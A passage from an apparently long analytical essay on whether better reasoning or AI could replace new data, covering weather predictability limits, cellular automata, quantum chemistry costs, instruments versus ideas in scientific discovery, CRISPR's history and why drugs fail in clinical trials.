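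In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason to expect a limit. Small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so an error in one cloud soon affects a thunderstorm, and later a whole weather system. The formula above assumes that λ is constant, but *Predictability in the large* finds that in strong turbulence λ is proportional to 1/δ². The length of a useful forecast is then proportional to 1 − (δ/Δ)², so it has a maximum even when the initial error is zero. An initial error half the size of the tolerable error already allows 75% of that maximum, and one a quarter of the size allows 94%, so perfect measurements would add only the last 6%. The atmosphere doesn't follow this rule exactly, but a similar effect would explain why forecasts have a maximum length. Simulations detailed enough to include storm clouds put it at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20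 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting program trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the recorded starting conditions until GraphCast's forecasts matched what happened. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such records, and they reduced forecast errors at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 cases, some forecast skill lasted for 33 days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably predictable for at least that long.

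No forecaster could have made these adjustments in time, because they depend on the weather they are supposed to predict. In the cases that reached 33 days, Vonich and Hakim had fitted the starting conditions to the first 32 days of weather. When they fitted them to only 14 days, errors after that grew about as fast as in ordinary forecasts. The match is still impressive, since the starting conditions contain only 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather they reproduce. But some of the adjustments apparently corrected GraphCast's own faults. At four days, they reduced GraphCast's errors by 62% but reduced the errors of Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, by only 21%.

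A more basic problem with using these programs to test the limit is that they can underestimate how fast tiny errors grow. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of different lengths. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as in physics-based models, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that records with long gaps leave out small, fast motions, so a program trained on them learns the average effect of these motions but not the rapid error growth they cause.

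*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that four newer AI models also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors, although it tested only one starting date. That growth is the supposed cause of the two-week limit, so a model that leaves it out can't show that the limit doesn't exist. Real-time forecasts that stayed accurate for a month would be much better evidence against the limit.

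The success of AI weather models supports the view that existing data contain more information than people expect. One earlier estimate put the records needed to forecast from past weather alone at 10^30 years, partly because it was based on finding a past day almost identical to today. AI models learn to forecast from about 40 years of records, though they still need fresh observations for every forecast.

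### Systems without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many natural systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find their future is to simulate or watch each step. His main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next value for each of the eight combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

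Some cellular automaton rules have an obvious shortcut. Under rule 128, a cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. An isolated block of 1,001 ones therefore loses one from each end at every step, and after *t* steps it has 1,001 − 2*t* left. Anyone can calculate the 400th row without working out the first 399.

Under rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, except when all three cells are 1. Starting from a single 1, the pattern goes

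1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001, …

and no known formula gives the millionth row for every possible starting row. Wolfram's assistant Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, if the starting row encodes the program. It follows that no general method can answer every question about the rule's long-term behaviour, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear. The proof doesn't show that every particular run lacks a shortcut.

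Wolfram conjectures more broadly that most automata that look complicated are irreducible, and that irreducible systems are common in nature and explain why physicists find complex systems so hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that scientists rarely want every detail. They looked for simpler rules that describe groups of cells and found them for 240 of the 256 automata.

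Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three, counted a group as 1 only if all three cells were 1, and looked only at every third step. The groups then follow rule 128 exactly, so the simple formula for shrinking blocks predicts part of what rule 146 does.

This shows that a complicated system can have predictable features, but they may not be the ones we care about. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote their paper, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules known to be irreducible. The simplest description they found for it is only that the sequence 01010 never appears after the first row. They found none for 16 rules, including rule 30, which also looks random. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that nearly every automaton has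 a simpler description at a large enough scale. Finding a useful one is cognitive work, and AI could do a lot more of it.

### The cost of exact quantum calculation

Chemistry follows from the quantum mechanics of electrons and atomic nuclei, whose equations physicists have known since the 1920s. The equations are hard to solve exactly because an exact description of many particles contains so much information. An electron's spin, for example, can point up or down, so two electrons have four combinations of spins: up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. A quantum description gives each combination its own number, and in general we can't calculate these numbers from separate descriptions of each electron. Describing three spins takes eight numbers, and describing *n* spins takes 2^*n*.

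Storing the general quantum state of 50 two-state particles takes about 10^15 numbers, which would fill about 18 million gigabytes. For 300 particles, it takes about 2 × 10^90 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Doubling a computer's memory makes room for only one more particle.

Chemists usually avoid the full list. The most popular method, density functional theory, uses only the average density of electrons at each point in space. In principle, one universal formula gives the exact energy from this density, but nobody has it in a usable form, so chemists use approximations. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) proved that an efficient version of the formula could be used to solve every problem in a class called QMA efficiently. Computer scientists believe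 that some problems in this class are too hard even for quantum computers, so an efficient universal formula probably doesn't exist.

That result concerns the worst case. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) points out that the proof encodes its hard problems in specially arranged magnetic fields, and that such results don't show how far the problems chemists care about are from being intractable. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) notes that it was still unknown whether the formula stays hard to compute for the lowest-energy states of electrons in ordinary molecules and materials. *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (2012) describes density functional theory as fast and reasonably accurate in practice.

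A quantum computer could efficiently simulate a material as it cools. So if finding the material's lowest-energy state is too hard even for a quantum computer, the material probably won't reach that state by cooling either, and chemists would seldom need to know it.

At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in a drug's calculated binding energy changes the predicted binding strength about fivefold, even though the error is only about a hundredth of the energy of a typical chemical bond. Approximations are also less reliable when many electrons strongly affect one another, as they do in some magnets, superconductors and metal-containing enzymes.

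### Choosing systems that are predictable

The main reply to all three obstacles is that engineers can often avoid them. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience*, the forum version of Heninger and Johnson's essay, says that a helpful AI would offer "plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Good pinball players avoid unpredictable motion by keeping the ball away from the bumpers. A commenter on *you can't predict a game of pinball* objects that Heninger's calculation doesn't limit how skilled a player can be, because it describes a table without a player.

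Engineers also often need only averages. A cubic metre of air contains about 10^25 molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The pressure is still very predictable, because an average over that many independent molecules varies randomly by only about three parts in ten trillion. Similarly, the atoms of a folding protein move chaotically, but the protein usually ends up in the same shape, so AlphaFold can predict the shape without following the atoms' movements.

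Another commenter points out that chaotic systems are easy to steer, since a tiny push can have a large effect. But the person steering has to know the system's current state and keep measuring it, because errors keep growing. Steering therefore relies on new data instead of prediction.

The reply is weaker when people can't choose the system. An engineer can reject an alloy that behaves unpredictably, but a doctor has to treat the patient who comes in. Averages can't always be predicted either. Heninger and Johnson describe some chaotic systems whose statistics change unpredictably, and others that settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on how they start. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable.

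| Obstacle | Question in materials | Question in biology | Easier question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Where exactly will a crack branch? | When will each neuron in a network fire? | How much load can the part carry on average? |
| Irreducibility (suspected, not proved) | Which pattern of crystals will form as this piece of metal cools? | How will one tumour evolve? | How large will the crystals be on average? |
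| Cost of quantum calculation | At what temperature does a new compound become superconducting? | How fast does an enzyme with several metal atoms work? | How long are the bonds in an ordinary molecule? |

The obstacles also differ in how far computing could replace experiments. In a chaotic system, a bigger computer can't make up for missing measurements. For a compound whose structure chemists already know, quantum calculation is limited only by computing power and the quality of the approximations, and in principle it needs no new data. But if a laboratory can make the compound in a week and measure it in an afternoon, the experiment may remain the easier way to get the answer.

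## Whether new instruments or new ideas start scientific revolutions

Some historians and scientists think that new instruments start most scientific revolutions, while others give more credit to new ideas. Even if instruments matter most, reasoning can help, because somebody has to think of each instrument before anyone can build it.

### Revolutions of concepts and revolutions of tools

The best-known account of revolutions driven by ideas is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science. Kuhn thought that scientists normally work within a *paradigm*, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. Results that don't fit the paradigm pile up until they cause a crisis, and eventually a new paradigm replaces the old one. The New York Review of Books gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who could not make sense of the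 motion of light until Einstein revised the concepts of space and time. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at Fifty* (Rees, 2012) explains that Kuhn believed scientists' discoveries depend largely on the questions they ask, and that these questions depend partly on their philosophical commitments.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian at Yale, gave more credit to the craft of making instruments. Galileo improved a Dutch spyglass, pointed it at the sky and saw moons around Jupiter that nobody had predicted. He had not built his telescopes to test Copernicus's theory. Peter Galison, a historian at Harvard, argued in *Image and Logic* (1997) that the instruments of particle physics have a history of their own, so physicists may keep the same kind of detector while their theories change.

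The physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven revolutions driven by concepts in the last 500 years, including those of Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein, and about twenty driven by tools. *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) quotes him as saying that Kuhn's picture, in which ideas drive revolutions, and the picture in which tools drive them are both true but incomplete, and that they differ mostly in emphasis.

For example, Greenwald (2012) recalls in *There Is Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method* that Albert Michelson designed his optical instruments partly to test the theory that light travels through a medium called the ether. He expected to detect the Earth's motion through the ether but found none, and this result helped to discredit the theory.

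### Counting discoveries

*Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) is the largest attempt to answer this question by counting discoveries. Krauss collected all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in the sciences or economics between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from seven books that list the greatest scientists or discoveries. He read the main publication for each one and recorded whether it described an observation, an experiment or a test of a hypothesis, and which methods and instruments it used.

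By this count, 75% of the 761 discoveries involved an experiment, 19% involved observation without an experiment, and 6% involved neither. Krauss also finds that every Nobel discovery required a "sophisticated" method or instrument, but he counts mathematics and statistics as methods, so the finding can't show that instruments matter more than thinking. For example, Roger Penrose's proof that black holes can form counts as a discovery that required a sophisticated method, although Penrose needed no instrument.

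Going by Krauss's figures, probably between 6% and 25% of major discoveries required no new data. The 6% is probably too low, because he counts the structure of DNA as observational, although James Watson and Francis Crick worked it out from X-ray images that others had made. The 25%, which is the share made without an experiment, is too high because it includes astronomers who made new observations. The true share would be higher if Nobel committees did not usually wait for experiments to confirm a theory before honouring it, and if there were a Nobel Prize in mathematics.

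Other counts of Nobel Prizes classify them by what the winners contributed.

| Count | Prizes covered | Methods or instruments | Theory | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald | 77 in physics, chemistry and medicine, 1991–2011 | 82% | 18% | No such category |
| Krauss | 533 in the sciences and economics, 1901–2022 | 28% | Not counted separately | 72%, including theory |
| *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* | Physics | 38% | 15% | 46% for new kinds of things, such as particles |

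The second row comes from Krauss's *Discovery tools* (2026) and the third from *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025). The share for methods ranges from 28% to 82% mainly because Greenwald used only two categories. He coded the prizes himself, and his award-by-award list puts the discovery of the tau particle under "method". The classifications also conflict in economics, where Krauss, in *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods*, attributes the major advances to new methods, while Greenwald says most prizes were for theory.

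Timing might be better evidence. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), also by Krauss, reports that about one in six major discoveries involved a lucky moment, but that even these tended to follow soon after a new tool. X-rays, for example, were discovered during experiments with a discharge tube, and other scientists with the same equipment could have found them. According to a description of Krauss's latest book on the bookseller Backstory's website, most discoveries now come within a few years of the tool they needed.

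This supports the case for tools, but scientists invent new methods all the time, so most research of any kind probably uses a fairly recent one. The data also include only successes. To learn how often a new instrument leads to a major discovery, Krauss would need a list of the instruments that didn't lead to one. A discovery's main publication may leave out the idea that made somebody want the instrument.

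### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that such discoveries become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge and tools. If they are right, a brilliant individual only makes a discovery happen a little sooner.

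When people make the same discovery independently, the gap between the first and the second suggests how long others overlooked it. The sociologist Robert Merton, working with Elinor Barber, studied 264 multiple discoveries in the early 1960s. In about a fifth of them, the discoverers were less than a year apart, but in about a third they were ten years apart or more. When the gap was that long, the knowledge and tools were often ready well before most people noticed. These figures leave out discoveries that only one person made.

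Price compared Merton's figures with a simple model in which 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples.

| People who make the same discovery | Merton's cases | Price's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The model fits well, except that very popular problems attract more people than chance would predict. In the model, exactly one person reaches for each of 368 apples, and nobody reaches for another 368. So even if every discovery is ready to be made, more than a third go unmade.

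The model also gives an estimate of what more thinking could achieve. With 2,000 blindfolded people, the number of apples picked would rise from 632 to 865, only 37% more. If the original 1,000 people could see which apples were free, they could pick all 1,000. AI systems that shared what they were working on might avoid much of the duplication. But once they had made the discoveries already within reach, further progress in the laboratory sciences would often have to wait for new instruments and data. The apple numbers depend on Price's choice of one person per apple, which he made to fit Merton's data.

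Kuhn used both tools and ideas to explain the discovery of the law of conservation of energy. In 1959 he described twelve scientists who arrived at parts of the law between about 1830 and 1850, though he thought they had not all discovered quite the same thing. To explain the timing, he cited interest in steam engines, new devices such as the battery that turned one form of energy into another, and a philosophical belief that all natural forces are related.

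### CRISPR

Dario Amodei uses CRISPR as an example of a discovery that came late because too few talented people were looking. In nature, CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses. A bacterium stores short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences in its own DNA. It copies the spacers into RNA, which guides a cutting protein to any virus with the same sequence. To edit genes, scientists now use the cutting protein Cas9 and supply their own guide RNA to make it cut the gene they want to change.

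| Year | Result | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues report strange repeats in the DNA of *E. coli* | Laboratory |
| 1993–2000 | Francisco Mojica finds similar repeats in about 20 species | Laboratory at first, then database searches |
| 2002 | Ruud Jansen and colleagues identify genes that lie next to the repeats | Computer analysis |
| 2005 | Three groups report that some spacers match viruses | Mostly computer comparison |
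| 2007 | Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues show that new spacers make bacteria immune | Laboratory |
| 2008 | Two groups show that RNA guides the system and that it targets DNA | Laboratory |
| 2010–2011 | Several groups find where it cuts, a second RNA it needs, and that Cas9 is the only protein needed for cutting | Laboratory |
| 2012 | Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues program purified Cas9 to cut chosen DNA | Laboratory, after designing a simpler guide RNA |
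| 2013 | Several groups edit genes in human cells | Laboratory |

Connecting the spacers with viruses was the step that depended most on thought. Mojica did this in 2003 by comparing about 4,500 spacers with public databases. Only 88 resembled a known sequence, and about two-thirds of those matched viruses or other mobile DNA. Several journals rejected his paper before it appeared in 2005.

Nobody could have made this comparison in 1987. Ishino's group had found only four spacers between its repeats. Even with the databases of 2003, Mojica's success rate of about 2% would have given only an 8% chance that any of the four resembled a known sequence. The main database, GenBank, held about 15 million letters of DNA in 1987, compared with about 36 billion in 2003.

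By about 2000, however, there were probably enough sequences for someone to notice the connection. If someone had noticed it then, and the later work had still taken seven years, scientists could have programmed Cas9 in about 2007. If better planning had also halved the laboratory time, they could have done it in 2003 or 2004. By this rough estimate, better thinking could have saved 5 to 9 of the 25 years. Amodei's claim that CRISPR editing could have come years earlier therefore seems right, but a lack of thought did not cause most of the delay.

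His case is stronger if the extra researchers also have laboratories. The equipment of the early 1990s was good enough to test whether the repeats protect bacteria from viruses. Nobody had a particular reason to try this, and Mojica guessed early on that the repeats helped cells share out their DNA when they divide. But a large enough group of scientists might have tested every plausible explanation.

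People also recognised that CRISPR could be useful before they could use it. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer pointed out that a system able to destroy chosen DNA could be very useful outside bacteria. They did not know about the second RNA that Cas9 needs to work. Charpentier's group found it by sequencing the RNA in a bacterium. Part of this RNA is complementary to the repeats, so a careful reader of the genome might have suspected that it existed, but only an experiment could show that Cas9 needs it.

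### How much of inventing an instrument is thinking

CRISPR is now a tool as well as a discovery, and X-ray diffraction is another tool that began with an idea. In 1912 Max von Laue reasoned that if X-rays were very short waves and crystals were regular arrays of atoms, a crystal should scatter X-rays into a pattern of spots. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping tried it that spring and saw the spots. X-ray diffraction later revealed the structures of DNA and thousands of proteins. Although the idea came from thinking, the test and almost all the later uses needed a laboratory.

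Krauss divides the development of a tool into five stages. Researchers run into the limits of an existing method, look for a solution in other fields, conceive a new method, build and test it, and then use it to make discoveries. Looking for a solution and conceiving a method are mostly cognitive work, unlike building and using the tool.

Krauss would object to giving thinking too much credit, because he finds that the ten Nobel-winning tools most often used in later prize-winning work all came from observation and experiment. He also finds that their inventors were usually practical researchers trying to fix a faulty method. Ernst Ruska, for example, repeatedly refined his electron lenses before his microscope worked well. Spescha (2026), in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, similarly argues that trial and error always has a blind component, because we would learn nothing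 new from a trial whose outcome we could foresee. Aircraft engineers still go through many designs, even with wind tunnels and good theories.

But the ten Nobel-winning tools leave out modern statistics, which Krauss includes in another version of his top ten, because its inventor, Ronald Fisher, never won a Nobel Prize. Fisher developed much of it with little more than a calculator while analysing crop records at an agricultural research station in England. Methods of this kind may be becoming more important. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) used a machine-learning program to classify more than 3 million papers and found that the share mainly presenting new methods rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. They attribute this partly to computers and software. An AI can write and test new software without a workshop, although it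 may still need new data to show that the results are right.

For physical instruments, the value of better thinking depends on how hard they are to build. PCR, a way of copying DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it, needed only "a test tube, a few simple reagents and a source of heat", in the words of its inventor, Kary Mullis. He thought of it in 1983, but another group had described the basic principle in 1971. PCR would have been much less useful in 1971, because short pieces of made-to-order DNA were hard to get and few genes had been sequenced. These obstacles were smaller by about 1980, so a good reasoner could probably have invented PCR a few years earlier than Mullis did.

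The LIGO gravitational-wave detectors are at the other extreme. In 1972, Rainer Weiss worked out the main sources of noise that such a detector would have to overcome, but LIGO did not record a wave until 2015. Better reasoning could have improved the design and avoided some mistakes in those 43 years, but engineers would still have had to build and test the mirrors and four-kilometre arms.

Six of the ten tools in Krauss's table cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices, though his figures seem to cover mainly materials, not wages or equipment the laboratories already had. Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $470, and the Large Hadron Collider, which grew out of it, is 27 kilometres around. An AI with good ideas for instruments could therefore make the most difference where a small laboratory can build the first version in a few weeks.

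## Why drugs fail in clinical trials and how many failures better prediction could avert

Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, even though scientists have usually studied them for years, chosen their targets for what seem good reasons, and seen them work in cells and animals. This makes medicine a hard test for the view that a strong enough reasoner needs little new data. A better reasoner could have avoided the failures that came from a poor choice of project, but not those that came from biology nobody had measured.

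### The three phases

| Stage | People | Main question | Usual length | Share that succeeded, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1–4 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | None | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | About a year | 91% |

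The number of people in each phase and the phase lengths come from the FDA's guide, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Multiplying the four success rates gives about 8%.

BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, put the share approved at 9.6% for 2006–2015, or 11.9% outside cancer. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 6.7% for 2014–2023, based on 10,954 programmes. Both counts come from the same database, so part of the fall is probably real. But each programme is one drug for one disease, so a company that tries a drug against five diseases and succeeds with one has a success rate of 20%, even though the drug was approved.

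Multiplying the rates also combines results from different drugs, because the drugs in Phase 3 in a given year are not the ones in Phase 1. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by comparing the number of drugs that large companies took into Phase 1 with the number that won a first approval. It finds a success rate of about 14%. Large companies may be better than small ones at choosing which drugs to test, so this doesn't show that the lower figures are wrong.

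### Reasons for failure

In 2016 Richard Harrison counted 218 drugs that had failed in Phase 2 or later between 2013 and 2015. Of the 174 for which companies gave a reason, about 52% did not work well enough and 24% were unsafe. Companies dropped the rest for commercial, strategic or practical reasons. John Arrowsmith and Philip Miller had found similar proportions, 56% and 28%, among 105 failures from 2011 and 2012. A more recent review, *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, attributes about half of failures to lack of effect and a quarter to lack of safety.

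A trial that fails for commercial reasons gives little evidence about whether the drug works. Verdiva Bio stopped a Phase 2 trial of a weight-loss pill after enrolling eight patients and called this a "business decision", according to BioSpace's *Verdiva ends mid-stage study of oral GLP-1 amid ‘market evolution’*. Companies might avoid some such trials with better market forecasts, but they can't foresee everything their rivals will do.

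Chemists can already predict some harms. For example, they routinely test whether a new compound blocks a channel in heart cells that keeps the heartbeat regular. Rare harms are harder to find. If a drug injures one patient in 1,000, doctors must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A reasoner could suspect the danger earlier, but only if existing evidence pointed to it.

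Drugs that don't work are the largest group of failures. Sometimes too little of the drug reaches the diseased tissue, or the target was chosen on the basis of animal results that other laboratories could not repeat. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that company scientists met this second problem in more than two-thirds of 57 projects. A careful company could have caught many of these failures. In other cases, the drug acts on its target as the chemists intended, but the patients get no better.

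### What better prediction would save

At the rates in the table, regulators approve about 8% of the drugs that enter trials, so a company tests 12.6 drugs on average for each approval. If the company could reject enough weak candidates before their first trial to raise the Phase 2 success rate from 29% to 50%, regulators would approve about 14%, and the company would test only 7.3 drugs for each approval.

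The cost per approval would fall by a smaller proportion. The table uses invented round figures of $10 million per drug for Phase 1, $30 million for Phase 2 and $150 million for Phase 3, which leave out laboratory work.

| | Phase 2 success 29% | Phase 2 success 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs tested per approval | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Cost of Phases 1 and 2 per approval | $322 million | $187 million |
| Cost of Phase 3 per approval | $284 million | $284 million |
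| Total | $606 million | $471 million |

The number of drugs tested falls by 42% but the cost falls by only 22%, because drugs that reach Phase 3 still fail there as often as before. With the same budget, the company would get about 1.3 times as many approvals.

Better prediction of failures does not shorten the trials of drugs that succeed. Those trials have a minimum length, as daraxonrasib's did. Patients would get more new drugs each year, but each drug would take as long as before to reach them.

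This would take surprisingly little evidence. Before Phase 2, a drug's odds of success are 29 to 71, and making them even takes 1.3 bits of evidence per drug. Out of every 100 drugs, the company could do this by rejecting 42 of the 71 that would fail and keeping all 29 that would succeed. If it also rejected 6 of the good drugs by mistake, it would have to reject 48 of the 71 failures, and nobody would ever find out which of the rejected drugs would have worked.

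### Genetic support

Human genetics can provide evidence of this kind. If people who inherit a less active version of some protein have fewer heart attacks, a drug that blocks the protein might prevent heart attacks. Parents pass on one version or another more or less at random, so this correlation is closer to an experiment than most are.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, checked 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease against published links between genes and traits. Drugs whose target had a genetic link to the disease were 2.6 times as likely as other drugs to get from Phase 1 to the market. This rose to 3.7 times for links found through inherited disorders, where the responsible gene is usually clearer. The overall advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3, which test whether drugs work.

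Only 4.8% of the pairs in active trials had genetic support. If 8% of all programmes succeed and genetic support makes success 2.6 times as likely, then about 7% of programmes without support succeed, compared with 19% of those with it. Companies that chose only supported targets might therefore more than double their success rate.

They might also gain less than that. Geneticists found most of these links after the drug programme had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that it is unclear how much a programme's odds of success improve when it starts from genetic support. One possible problem is that a genome scan often points to several neighbouring genes, and researchers may favour the one that a successful drug already acts on. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner,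 2019) found that links from inherited disorders did predict later successes, which is better evidence. Outsiders have struggled to check the 2.6 figure because it depends on a commercial database, but *ct-validation* now offers free software for repeating this kind of analysis.

A genetic link is much more useful for choosing between drug projects than for finding a drug. Minikel and colleagues looked at 217 genes that genome scans had linked to type 2 diabetes before 2020. Only one gene without stronger genetic evidence was the target of a marketed diabetes drug. Among 19 genes linked to diabetes through inherited disorders, four were targets of marketed drugs.

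Even so, a good reader could do a lot with the existing genetic findings. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have tested only 1.1% of the gene–disease pairs that have genetic support. When a genetic finding did inspire a drug programme, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the finding. An AI that worked through these findings as they appeared could shorten the wait, but it would depend on people continuing to sequence and examine very large numbers of volunteers.

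### Two heart drugs that should have worked

In 2026 two drugs failed in large trials even though genetic evidence seemed to support both. One of them, pelacarsen, lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. About one person in five has high levels, which are mostly inherited and associated with more heart disease. An earlier trial had shown that the drug cut Lp(a) by 80%, so success looked close to certain, according to HealthDay's *Cardiologists Expected This New Drug To Prevent Heart Attacks* (2026).

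Novartis tested it on 8,323 patients in a seven-year trial. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that Lp(a) fell by 78%, but there was no change in how soon patients had a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event.

There are several possible explanations. Lp(a) may be a sign of risk and not a cause. It may do its damage over a lifetime, in which case lowering it in people who already have heart disease comes too late. The trial may also have missed a small benefit, because 35% of patients on the drug stopped taking it early, compared with 18% on the placebo. BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026) mentions an analysis in which 9.1% of patients on pelacarsen had an event, against 10.4% on the placebo. But among patients who took their injections without interruption,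 the figures were 11% and 10.1%, which is no help to the drug. (People who keep taking a drug can differ from those who stop, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one.)

Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, describes the evidence for ziltivekimab, a drug that blocks the inflammatory protein IL-6. Genetic studies had linked stronger IL-6 signalling to heart disease. In Phase 2, ziltivekimab lowered a standard blood marker of inflammation by 77% to 92%, depending on the dose. Another drug, which blocks an earlier step in the same chain of signals, had already reduced cardiovascular events by 15%.

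The first Phase 3 trial of ziltivekimab followed 6,376 patients for a median of 3.7 years. Patients on the drug had events at 0.99 times the rate of those on the placebo (margin of error 0.88 to 1.11), and more of them had serious infections. Analysts at one bank had estimated a 55% chance that the drug would reduce events by at least 15%, while the head of science at Novo Nordisk, which owns the drug, had repeatedly called the trial high risk, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Nordisk left praying to Artemis and Hermes to salvage CKD program*. In September the company stopped two more ziltivekimab trials early.

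Both drugs seem to have failed because of biology nobody had measured. Many specialists had thought hard about them, and the existing data were as consistent with failure as with success. Bloomberg's *Novartis Drug Fails Key Test for New Heart Disease Approach* notes that it had never been clear whether lowering Lp(a) would prevent heart attacks. A superintelligence might have been less confident than the analysts were, but to find out, someone still had to lower Lp(a) in thousands of people and wait to see whether they had fewer heart attacks.

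### AstraZeneca's change of method

AstraZeneca's record suggests that poor choices cause many failures too. In 2005–2010, only 4% of the drugs its scientists put forward for development got through Phase 3. The company then began checking whether each project had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial prospects. Paul Morgan and colleagues at the company reported in 2018 that the success rate had risen to 19% in 2012–2016.

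AstraZeneca changed in other ways during these years, so comparing the company before and after can't show how much the five questions contributed. But success rates across the industry did not improve nearly as much, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation. Some of the questions, such as whether genetics supports the target, call mainly for thought, while others, such as whether enough of the drug gets into the diseased tissue, need measurements. Part of the improvement therefore came from doing better experiments earlier. Even after the improvement, about four in five of the company's drugs failed.

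### Predictive validity

The *predictive validity* of a test is how well its result tracks the result that matters, for example how well a drug's effect in mice tracks its effect in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, use predictive validity to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists can now make and screen far more compounds. In their model, a small loss of predictive validity can cancel out a huge increase in the number of compounds screened.

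A simplified model shows why. Suppose the true value of compounds to patients follows a bell curve, and a laboratory picks the compound that scores best on its test. On average, that compound's true value equals its score multiplied by the correlation between scores and true values, with both value and score measured in standard deviations above the average compound.

| Compounds screened | Best score, on average | True value if the correlation is 0.5 | True value if the correlation is 0.6 |
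|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the choice of compound more than screening ten times as many. A laboratory that screens 10,000 compounds would have to screen about 300,000 to gain as much without raising the correlation.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests fall out of use once they have led to good drugs for a disease, because companies then move on to diseases for which the tests are worse. This would help explain why drug development got harder while its tools got better.

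Computers make it easier to consider more compounds, but that is the less valuable improvement in the model. AlphaFold can help chemists see where a molecule might bind to a protein, but not whether blocking that protein will help a patient. An AI that reasoned better could study the records of past trials to learn which animal and cell tests had predicted the results well. This would be harder for a disease that no drug has yet helped, because there are no successes to compare the tests with.

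### Forecasting trials with AI

Some companies now use AI to predict trial results directly. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up that simulates patients and gave Reuters its forecasts for six trials before the results were known. Five were right, including the forecast that ziltivekimab's first trial would fail. The sixth wrongly predicted success for pelacarsen. The company's co-founder said afterwards that the simulation had left out inherited differences in the size of the Lp(a) particle.

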